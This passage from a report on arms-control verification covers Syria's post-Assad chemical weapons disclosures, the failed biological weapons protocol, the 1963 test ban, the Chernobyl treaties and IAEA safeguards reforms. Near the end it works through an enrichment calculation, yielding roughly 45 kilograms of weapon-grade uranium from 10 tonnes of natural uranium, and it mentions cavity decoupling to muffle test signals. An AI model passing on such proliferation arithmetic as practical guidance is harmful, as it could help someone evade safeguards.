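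Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame and told its supporters to "cool their ardour", according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. By September, however, Russia and China were commending Syria's progress in destroying the materials, as L'Orient Today reports.

Syria added 42 of the aerial bombs to its declaration, and inspectors verified their destruction in August, the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in the country since 2014. In September, Nakamitsu told the Council that Syria had also found another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In July, the OPCW Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration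 of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. The original terms had required Syria to complete its declaration first, but member states had since agreed to let the Council take progress into account.

The search continued in early November, when an OPCW team identified more equipment that may have helped to make or deliver chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). On 26 November, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, the state news agency reported in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

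### How much the earlier inspectors missed

The hidden munitions do not make the work of 2013 and 2014 a failure, because inspectors and donor governments removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country at war. The finds so far consist of dozens of munitions and unspecified amounts of chemicals, and the 42 bombs destroyed in August were empty. But small amounts matter much more for chemical weapons than for a nuclear programme, because an army needs only a few bombs to attack a town and a government can hide them in an ordinary store.

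The inspectors' suspicions were well founded. The OPCW had been telling member states for years that Syria's declaration was unreliable, and Syrian and Russian officials had dismissed its doubts. But its staff could not work out where to search from contradictions in documents alone. They made much faster progress once they could read the programme's files and question its scientists without Assad's officials in charge. The IAEA's inquiry into Syria's bombed reactor also moved forward only after Assad fell.

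Some useful intelligence may have existed earlier. Soon after Assad fell, Israel bombed what its foreign minister called Syria's "residual chemical weapons capabilities", so it evidently thought it knew where some of them were. It is unclear whether Israel knew the locations in 2017 or learned them later. Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it, so it could not demand a challenge inspection itself, but it could have passed coordinates to a government that could. The bombing probably made the inspectors' job harder. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, partly blames Israeli strikes for the difficulty of finding what remains. He told Arms Control Today in May that he doubted Syria would ever be able to produce a "100-percent accurate" declaration.

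## Biological weapons: discoveries that produced no inspectorate

No international agency inspects for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans governments from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons, and nearly every state has joined it. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls the convention "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". A party that suspects another can only ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Only Russia has made such a complaint, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine over laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected its request for an inquiry.

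After the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, it became known that the Soviet Union and Iraq had both run large secret weapons programmes. These discoveries gave governments good reason to want stronger verification.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. The United States raised the outbreak in March 1980, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had no right to send inspectors.

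Proof came more than a decade later, in the early 1990s, when Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues interviewed victims' families and plotted where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the laboratory. Animals had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Bad meat would not have produced cases along the path of the wind.

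Suspicions about Sverdlovsk helped produce the confidence-building measures agreed in 1986 and expanded in 1991. These are yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Nobody checks the reports, and for decades most parties did not submit them. The Soviet Union submitted reports while continuing its weapons programme.

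### Russia's admission and the three-country visits

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad research institute, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons on a vast scale. Britain and the United States raised this privately with Moscow, partly because they wanted its cooperation on nuclear arms. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where they saw a chamber for testing explosive devices and did not believe their hosts' explanations.

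Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in early 1992 and banned it in April. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That September the three governments agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites were to follow.

Teams visited civilian sites in Russia, the United States and Britain in 1993 and 1994, and then the process stalled. Russia wanted matching access to American and British military sites, and the governments never agreed on the rules. Western experts therefore never entered the Russian military laboratories that worried them most. Unlike Iraq, Russia had not lost a war, and nobody could force it to open the laboratories.

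### Iraq, 1995

Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, as the ceasefire terms required. That autumn, UN inspectors visited Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad that had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq said the plant made animal feed, which its fermenters could also have produced.

The inspectors eventually uncovered the programme by comparing Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to culture bacteria, with its medical needs. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in the late 1980s. Its hospitals needed only a small fraction of this, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them in weapons. After Kamel's defection in August, it admitted filling 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with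 them. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

Iraq's disclosures made talks that had already begun more urgent. The convention's parties had commissioned a study of verification methods in 1991, and in 1994 they set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group started work in 1995.

### What the draft protocol would have required

In March 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text that would have created an organisation with its own inspectors and given them three tasks.

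- Parties would have made yearly declarations of their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain work with dangerous agents.
- Small teams would have visited some declared sites, chosen at random, for a couple of days after about two weeks' notice. The host would have decided how much they saw. If a declaration looked wrong, inspectors could have sought clarification and proposed a further visit.
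- A party could have requested an investigation of a suspected attack, a suspicious outbreak or a suspect facility.

An investigation of a facility would have needed majority approval from the organisation's executive council, making it a much weaker right than challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needs no such approval. Still, the protocol would have let other governments seek an investigation in Sverdlovsk within weeks of the outbreak, when hospital records and tissue samples were fresh.

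### The American objections and the replies

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States was "unable to support the current text, even with changes", and he opposed continuing the negotiations, the Arms Control Association reported. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives two main reasons. The protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance", and it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". US officials also feared that it would weaken export controls on dangerous agents and equipment.

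A made-up example shows why the complaint about detection is serious. Suppose parties declare 5,000 sites, one of which conceals weapons work, and inspectors visit 100 a year at random. They have a 2 per cent chance of visiting the weapons site each year. If they would recognise the weapons work on half of such visits, the chance of catching it is 1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over a decade. If 5 per cent of legitimate sites also look suspicious, inspectors will raise about five false alarms a year. If the government doesn't declare the weapons site, random visits to declared sites will never find it.

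Supporters did not expect random visits alone to catch a cheat. A false declaration gives other governments something specific to disprove, as Iraq's import records disproved its story about growth medium. The possibility of a visit also makes a legitimate vaccine plant a riskier place to hide weapons work. James Leonard, a former US ambassador, accepted that the protocol was imperfect but told Congress two weeks before the United States rejected it that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by completing it, according to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). American negotiators had pressed for narrower declarations and tighter limits on visits, so they were partly responsible for the weakness they complained about.

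The worry about commercial secrets was more serious than it had been for chemicals. A drug company may spend years developing a strain of microbe, and a visitor could steal it by carrying off a few living cells. To prevent this, the draft let hosts control access and refuse sampling on routine visits, which made the visits even less likely to detect anything.

The argument over defence secrets became public in September 2001, when the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of producing biological agents, and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. The government called the work defensive. The Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that a Pentagon spokeswoman denied that secrecy about the work had motivated the rejection of the protocol, but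 also said "it would make it very hard to do biodefense". The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), an academic journal, replied that other states would generally find it reassuring if governments routinely declared the location and general nature of such work. When the same facts leak to the press, they can encourage other governments to begin provocative work. This is a good argument for declaring that a programme exists, but a weaker one for disclosing details such as which vaccines a new strain can defeat.

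The objection about exports was the weakest. Some developing countries had wanted the protocol to ban groups of states from coordinating export controls, but failed to get this into the text. Congress's auditors later found that the protocol would not have harmed those controls, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* (2003).

### The anthrax letters

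Governments were disappointed by the US decision, and Cuba and Iran criticised it most harshly (Rissanen, 2001, *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*). But within two weeks the other governments had decided not to "do a Kyoto" (Rissanen, 2001, *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*), meaning they would not finish the agreement without the United States, which had rejected the Kyoto climate protocol that spring. The session ended in August without even an agreed report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001), a disarmament research group.

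About a month later, somebody began posting anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others. On 10 October, five days after the first death, a US official told the United Nations that the American position on the protocol had not changed. According to the Acronym Institute, she said the 11 September attacks had reinforced the view that governments should concentrate on the use of biological weapons. At the convention's review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. When it resumed, the parties agreed only to hold annual discussions.

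The letters showed that an anthrax attack on the United States was possible, but they did little to support the case for inspecting governments. In 2010 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. The protocol would have required the United States to declare that laboratory, but visiting inspectors would have had almost no chance of noticing an employee who misused a flask of spores. Tighter security inside American laboratories was a more direct remedy, and Washington could adopt it without a treaty.

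### Why no inspectorate followed

Biological work is harder to verify than nuclear or chemical work. Bacteria multiply, so there is no fixed stock to count, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. Fluegel notes that some experts now think true verification may be impossible. Iraq partly supports their view, since inspectors walked through Al Hakam and could not prove what it was for. But inspectors eventually exposed the programme through interviews, import records and years of access. These difficulties mean a modest protocol would have missed a lot, but they do not make inspection useless.

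Resistance from laboratories and companies better explains why no inspectorate was created. The three-country visits broke down over military sites, and American drug firms lobbied against intrusive visits under the protocol. The US chemical industry, by contrast, had helped to design the inspection rules for the chemical convention. Inspectors would have needed deeper access to detect anything, but that access would have exposed more secrets. Biological weapons may therefore be a case in which no level of inspection is workable, a possibility that Coe and Vaynman's model allows.

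The American rejection determined when the talks ended, because the group worked by consensus and any participant could block agreement. The other states could have opened a treaty for signature without the United States, as supporters of the landmine ban had done in 1997, but they chose not to. The rejection also cannot explain why the visits to Russia had stalled seven years earlier. Even with American support, the protocol might have failed, because the dispute over export controls was unresolved and another participant could have blocked it.

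### The current working group

At their 2022 review conference, the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group works by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which delegates have since revised, recommends another working group rather than an inspectorate. The new group would develop verification measures, including mandatory declarations, visits and investigations, and consider whether a new agency is needed. It would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner. The draft would also increase the convention's secretariat from four staff to seven.

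By February 2026 delegates agreed that the further group should exist but disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted it to consider only the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Others wanted to include Article X's promise of peaceful cooperation, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record of the talks. Delegates also disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding. In August, a Dutch diplomat found a compromise on scope, under which the new group would look at banned activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery.

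The United States, which ended the last negotiation, is no longer the only obstacle. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that recent objections have come mostly from Iran and Russia, although the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding".

The US position had seemed to shift in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the plan to the COVID-19 pandemic, which he blamed on reckless experiments. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel, who urged diplomats to use the political opening even though AI would not solve the verification problem.

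At a meeting in Geneva that December, a senior State Department official gave few details. He suggested that AI could help governments to complete their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He added that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. In August 2026 the United States and Germany held another event on AI tools. Its description, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, distinguished near-term uses from those that need better models and more data. More capable models may arrive soon, but the data depend on what governments are willing to report. Software might detect that a country's purchases of growth medium do not match its declared vaccine output,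 but someone would still have to visit the country to find out why.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the working group's report. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warns that the process could collapse without a deal. Delegates accepted each paragraph on the assumption that the whole report would pass, so if it failed, nothing they had agreed would be binding. The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, leaving delegates five days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still had no way to verify compliance.

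## The test ban and Chernobyl: fast treaties without inspectors

Disputes over inspection held up the biological weapons talks for decades. After two other crises, governments agreed on treaties within months, partly because they left out intrusive inspection. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1986, governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents five months after the explosion at Chernobyl.

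### Telling a test from an earthquake

The campaign for a test ban began with the fallout from a U.S. hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific in March 1954. The bomb exploded with almost twice the expected force, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Talks on ending tests began the next year. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, an official history, calls verification the "central and most persistent barrier" to agreement, especially for underground tests.

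Tests in the open air scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect, and underwater tests make sounds that carry across oceans. Distant instruments may detect a deep underground test only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. To tell the two apart, seismologists at the time relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should first rise at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault and the ground first drops at some stations, so a clear drop ruled out an explosion. But background vibration often hid the first movement of a small earthquake, and then only a visit to the site could rule out an explosion.

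In 1958 experts from both blocs recommended a network of about 170 monitoring posts. They thought it could identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists soon became more pessimistic. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from explosions of that size. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical dispute, puts the true number at about zero. Albert Latter, another American, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavern could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a ban was studying ways to evade one.

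One reason for the error was the way American experts converted seismic magnitude into explosive power. They used a formula based on tests in Nevada,

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which by this formula meant about 19 kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, seismologists later found that

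m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

There, magnitude 4.75 corresponded to only 2.5 kilotons, so the proposed limit would have been much stricter on Soviet tests than the Americans realised. They had little way of knowing this because the Soviet Union did not test underground until October 1961. It had reported a large chemical explosion in 1960 that produced surprisingly strong waves, but Latter did not accept the report because it lacked supporting details. Soviet secrecy thus made the case for inspection look stronger than it was.

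### Three inspections or seven

The Cuban missile crisis revived an old Soviet concession on test-ban inspections. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". On 19 December 1962, two months after the crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy that the end of the crisis had made it easier to agree on a test ban, and again offered two or three inspections a year.

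Khrushchev also thought he was accepting an American figure. Soviet officials believed that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four inspections in private conversation. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, records his explanation that no interpreter had been present. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that he would accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. By February the United States had come down to seven inspections, while the Soviet Union stayed at two or three.

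The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) reported the evidence behind the American figure. The Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 each year. Distant stations could definitely identify 20 of them and find signs of an earthquake in another 75, which left 75 unidentified.

Suppose the Soviet Union hid ten tests among those 75 earthquakes, and inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test when they visited one. Seven inspections would give them a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and three would give them 32 per cent. If there were only one hidden test, the chances would be 9 and 4 per cent. Inspectors could improve these odds by using location and intelligence to pick the most suspicious events. Neither seven nor three inspections guaranteed detection, and Daley is right that both numbers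 were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

A compromise of five inspections might not have saved the comprehensive ban. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the area to inspect, the nationality of the inspectors and the number of automatic recording stations. Senator Thomas Dodd argued that the proposed system offered no guarantee against cheating. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban even if Khrushchev had accepted a number of inspections proposed by the Americans.

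### A treaty in ten days

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a test ban that excluded underground tests. Western leaders had suggested such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it each time. Both sides believed they could detect tests in the air, in space and under water with their own instruments, so neither would have to admit inspectors.

Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and Khrushchev immediately ruled out even the two or three inspections he had offered in December. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon, as Kimball and Boese (2003) recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The negotiators worked from a Western draft of August 1962 and finished in ten days. The treaty, signed on 5 August, created no monitoring organisation and did not mention verification. It allowed underground tests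 as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border.

The missile crisis had made both leaders more eager for an agreement but had not eased Khrushchev's fear of spies. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for this combination.

Kennedy also had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who endorsed the treaty in return for an extensive underground testing programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. The treaty achieved its most immediate purpose, greatly reducing fallout, but did little to slow the development of weapons.

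### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

On the morning of 28 April 1986, staff at Forsmark, a nuclear power station on Sweden's east coast, found radioactivity on workers passing through a gate monitor. The station notified the national radiation authority at about 10 a.m., according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden* (1986). The ground near the station was contaminated too, but Jensen and Lindhe describe in *Monitoring the fallout* how similar readings soon came in from all along the coast, so the source had to be elsewhere.

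Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, Time reported. At 9 p.m. a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The newsreader did not say that the reactor had exploded more than two days earlier or how much radiation had escaped. The Soviet government gave a full account only on 25 August, according to The Option Space, an AI governance newsletter.

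No treaty had clearly required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. After a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, governments had considered such a treaty but expected the negotiations to take too long. The IAEA instead issued voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. After Chernobyl, negotiators turned this preparatory work into two binding treaties in four months, as *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) recounts. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September 1986.

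The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a copy of the first treaty, sets out what a government must do if an accident could send a significant amount of radiation into another country. The government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and any protective measures, and answer reasonable requests for more information. Each party must keep a contact point open at all times. The duty covers any reactor, including a military one, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional.

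The second treaty, the Assistance Convention, commits governments to cooperate when one needs help after a nuclear accident. A government may ask for experts or equipment, and others decide whether they can send them. Foreign specialists may therefore enter a damaged plant only if the host asks, and they come to help rather than to check whether the host has told the truth.

Neither treaty gives inspectors a right of entry. The most obvious failure had been the lack of a warning, which a duty to report addressed directly. A government that hid a large release would also probably be caught, because its neighbours could detect the radiation on their own territory, as Sweden had. The notification treaty lets a country with no nuclear plants ask the IAEA to study a radiation monitoring system if a neighbour has plants but has not joined the treaty. The test ban also relied on evidence that could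 be detected from abroad.

A reporting duty does not make a reactor safer, however. In 1989 Berthold Moser, an Austrian lawyer, called Chernobyl's design so risky that hardly any other country would have authorised it, and noted that 17 or 18 such reactors were still running in the Soviet Union. The 1986 treaties gave foreigners no right to inspect them. Governments had long regarded the safety of power stations as a domestic matter because a power station, unlike an aircraft or a ship, never leaves the country.

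### Peer review and Fukushima

Governments addressed reactor safety more slowly. A 1991 conference called for an international safety regime, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It requires parties to regulate their civil nuclear power plants, assess their safety and prepare for emergencies. Every three years each party submits a report on its own performance, and the other parties question it at a closed meeting.

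The drafters called the Convention on Nuclear Safety an "incentive convention" because it relies on a shared interest in safety rather than penalties. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA credit it with improvements between meetings and a growing willingness to publish the reports. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined. The parties that met that year concluded that all those present were complying, but this is weak evidence because each government wrote its own report. IAEA teams have also reviewed safety at plants since 1982, but only when the government invites them.

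The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but, as The Option Space notes, produced only a non-binding action plan. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, had proposed that international experts review reactors chosen at random, but the plan that members adopted in September merely encouraged governments to invite reviews. Much of Fukushima's fallout landed in the Pacific, and the duty to notify neighbours already existed, which helps explain the weaker response. The remaining issue was outside scrutiny of reactors, which governments had also avoided after Chernobyl.

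### SARS and Covid-19

Disease outbreaks have led to similar reforms. When SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003, the International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the rules in 2005. A government must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international health emergency. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports and offer to help investigate on site. If the government declines the offer, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries, but it cannot send a team in.

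The WHO did not gain that power after Covid-19 either. Its experts studying the origin of the virus reached Wuhan in January 2021, about a year after the outbreak became known, on terms negotiated with China. Amendments to the regulations in 2024 added a higher alert level, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee to support implementation. The pandemic agreement of May 2025 covers matters such as prevention and access to vaccines, but expressly gives the WHO no authority to dictate national policies.

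*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments respond best to a crisis when they can build on existing institutions. The speed of the Chernobyl treaties fits this argument, since the IAEA was ready to draft them. But the WHO was also well established when both diseases appeared, and its members still kept control over who could enter their territory.

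### Did the easy part help with the hard part?

Kennedy called the test ban "an important first step", and The Option Space describes it as scaffolding for later agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty brought in inspectors, but mainly for countries without nuclear weapons. US officials had also begun exploring a non-proliferation treaty in December 1962, before the test ban existed. The superpowers did not inspect each other's missile sites until 1988, under the INF Treaty.

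Kimball and Boese credit the test ban with showing that bitter rivals could agree, but they also think it weakened the campaign for a complete ban. Once mushroom clouds and most new fallout had gone, the public had less reason to press for one. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. The main remaining obstacle was that governments wanted to keep testing. When other parties tried to extend the treaty to underground tests in 1991, the United States said it would block the change.

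Governments finally completed a comprehensive test ban in 1996. If 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approve an inspection, the inspected country cannot refuse, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2025). But the treaty has never entered into force, so nobody can demand an inspection yet.

Settling for the limited treaty in July 1963 was reasonable, because Khrushchev had already ruled out inspections and waiting would have meant more fallout. But by the time better instruments made a complete ban easier to verify, public pressure had faded. The technical progress came more from the failed negotiations than from the treaty. Starting around 1960, doubts about detection had led the United States to increase its spending on seismology from about $0.7 million a year to many times that. Negotiators could have used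 this progress by setting a date to reconsider underground tests. Instead, the treaty declared the aim of ending all tests, set no deadline, and let any of its three original parties veto an amendment.

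## The Khan network and small quantities protocols: a failed reform and a quiet one

After Chernobyl, negotiators finished two treaties within months, partly because the IAEA had already done much of the preparatory work. In 2005 the agency's Board took up two proposals to strengthen safeguards. One followed the exposure of the Khan nuclear smuggling network and had the American president's support, but it had no text ready to adopt and produced nothing. The other, which did have a text, closed a loophole for states with very little nuclear material, and the Board approved it four months after receiving the details.

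### A confession and two responses

On 4 February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a former Pakistani nuclear official, admitted on television that he had run a network trafficking in nuclear weapons technology. Boureston and Ferguson write in *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* that it had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Ordinary safeguards were poorly suited to catching such a network, because they tracked nuclear material and Khan's associates sold technology. The network was also based in Pakistan, which was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so new duties for treaty members might have exposed the buyers but would not have applied to Pakistan.

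The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Every state, including Pakistan, now had to maintain "appropriate effective controls" to keep materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from proliferators and terrorists. Governments also had to report their controls to a new committee. Boureston and Ferguson mainly criticize the resolution for never adequately defining "effective". The resolution also created no inspectors to check the reports' accuracy. But smuggling is largely a matter for customs officers and police, so national controls were a sensible response to Khan's methods.

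On 11 February, a week after Khan's confession, President George W. Bush had proposed something closer to inspection, a special committee of the IAEA Board to "focus intensely on safeguards and verification". Only governments "in good standing" could join, which would have excluded those under investigation, such as Iran. The United States did not present a formal proposal to the Board until March 2005, and the Board approved the committee on 17 June. Officials called it Committee 25.

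### A committee without an agenda

The other members had attached many conditions by then. The committee would last two years and could only make recommendations to the Board. It could not interfere with the safeguards department, duplicate the work of the agency's expert advisory group, or reopen decisions of Committee 24, which had negotiated the Additional Protocol. Nor could it propose anything that might make states more reluctant to accept that protocol. China insisted on keeping the balance between preventing proliferation and promoting peaceful nuclear work. The United States had to drop its membership test, which meant Iran could take part.

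These conditions restricted the committee's work, but members had not agreed on its agenda. American officials wanted it to consider enforcement, smuggling networks, nuclear terrorism and ways to get every state to adopt the Additional Protocol. Other governments preferred to examine powers the agency already had but rarely used. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, described the committee in very broad terms, as a "reality check" on whether safeguards could meet new threats, as Kerr reported in *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards*.

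The committee first met on 11 November 2005. Yukiya Amano, the Japanese ambassador who chaired the Board, declined to lead it, and members eventually agreed on Taous Feroukhi of Algeria. In January 2006 the agency's staff offered proposals in three areas:

- Governments would help the agency to expand its own laboratory and the outside laboratories that analyse environmental samples.
- They would voluntarily give it more satellite images and more training in interpreting them.
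- They would voluntarily tell it about suspicious inquiries from buyers and about exports they had refused to license.

The proposal on trade was the most relevant to Khan's methods. A refused export can show, long before there is a plant to inspect, that a government or a smuggler is trying to buy centrifuge parts. But delegates complained that the papers had arrived too late to study, they argued at length about what the laboratories would cost, and the meeting ended without a decision.

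The staff then wrote two longer papers, one with 11 proposals and the other with six on satellite images. The chair and some members wanted to send technical questions to working groups of experts. Gregory Schulte, the American ambassador, expected this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Efforts to Strengthen IAEA Safeguards Advance* (2006), but other members blocked it. The full committee therefore had to discuss laboratory capacity in sessions that often opened with prepared statements from blocs of states. It asked the staff to put the proposals in a single list, grouped by whether they relied on existing legal powers, voluntary action or new technical capabilities. The proposals hardly changed in substance, and members kept arguing about them.

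On 14 February 2007 the chair announced that the committee could not agree on the wording of a single recommendation. The committee held one more meeting, to issue a report on its activities. Mayhew notes that at the last substantive meeting, delegates were still saying that the committee needed a programme of work.

### Money and mistrust

Much of the resistance came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Its representatives repeatedly said that no decision should affect the budget. Developing countries also warned against funding verification at the expense of technical cooperation, the agency's help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The committee spent a good part of its early meetings discussing how to fund itself.

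The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 had left many governments suspicious of an American plan for stronger inspections. In its statements at the first several meetings, the movement rejected "unilateralism". In May 2005, a month before the Board created the committee, governments had also held a bitter conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons were frustrated that the nuclear powers were disarming so slowly, and objected to taking on more obligations themselves. Middle Eastern delegates used the committee's meetings to raise Israel's nuclear status.

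Mayhew concludes that Committee 25 failed because it never had a clear purpose or problem to solve, whereas Committee 24 had started with a draft text after years of consultation. This is persuasive, but the mistrust was part of the reason the mandate was vague. The United States needed the support of governments that feared a more specific mandate, so it accepted a vague one, which allowed those governments to stall the committee. Several of the proposals were voluntary and fairly modest, which suggests that their content was not the main obstacle.

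### The small quantities exemption

The Board's other reform that year concerned small quantities protocols, which the agency had offered since 1971. Under the standard text of 1974, a state could have most of the detailed procedures in its safeguards agreement suspended if it had no nuclear material in a reactor or other nuclear facility and kept its total holdings below certain limits:

| Material | Limit |
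|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kilogram (or a larger amount of enriched uranium, depending on its enrichment) |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium with more than 0.5 per cent uranium-235 | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium with less than 0.5 per cent uranium-235 | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The exemption spared countries such as Andorra and Benin from paperwork and visits that would have achieved little. But it suspended the agency's right to inspect and the state's duty to submit an initial report on its nuclear material. Inspectors therefore couldn't check whether a state had qualified for the exemption, or whether it still did years later.

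The limits were also higher than the name suggests. If an enrichment plant takes in F kilograms of uranium, the amount of enriched uranium it produces is

P = F(x_f − x_w) / (x_p − x_w)

where x_f, x_p and x_w are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste. Suppose a state feeds 10 tonnes of natural uranium, with 0.7 per cent uranium-235, into a secret plant that makes 90 per cent enriched uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste. It would get about 45 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. This contains 40 kilograms of uranium-235, well above the agency's 25-kilogram threshold for a possible bomb.

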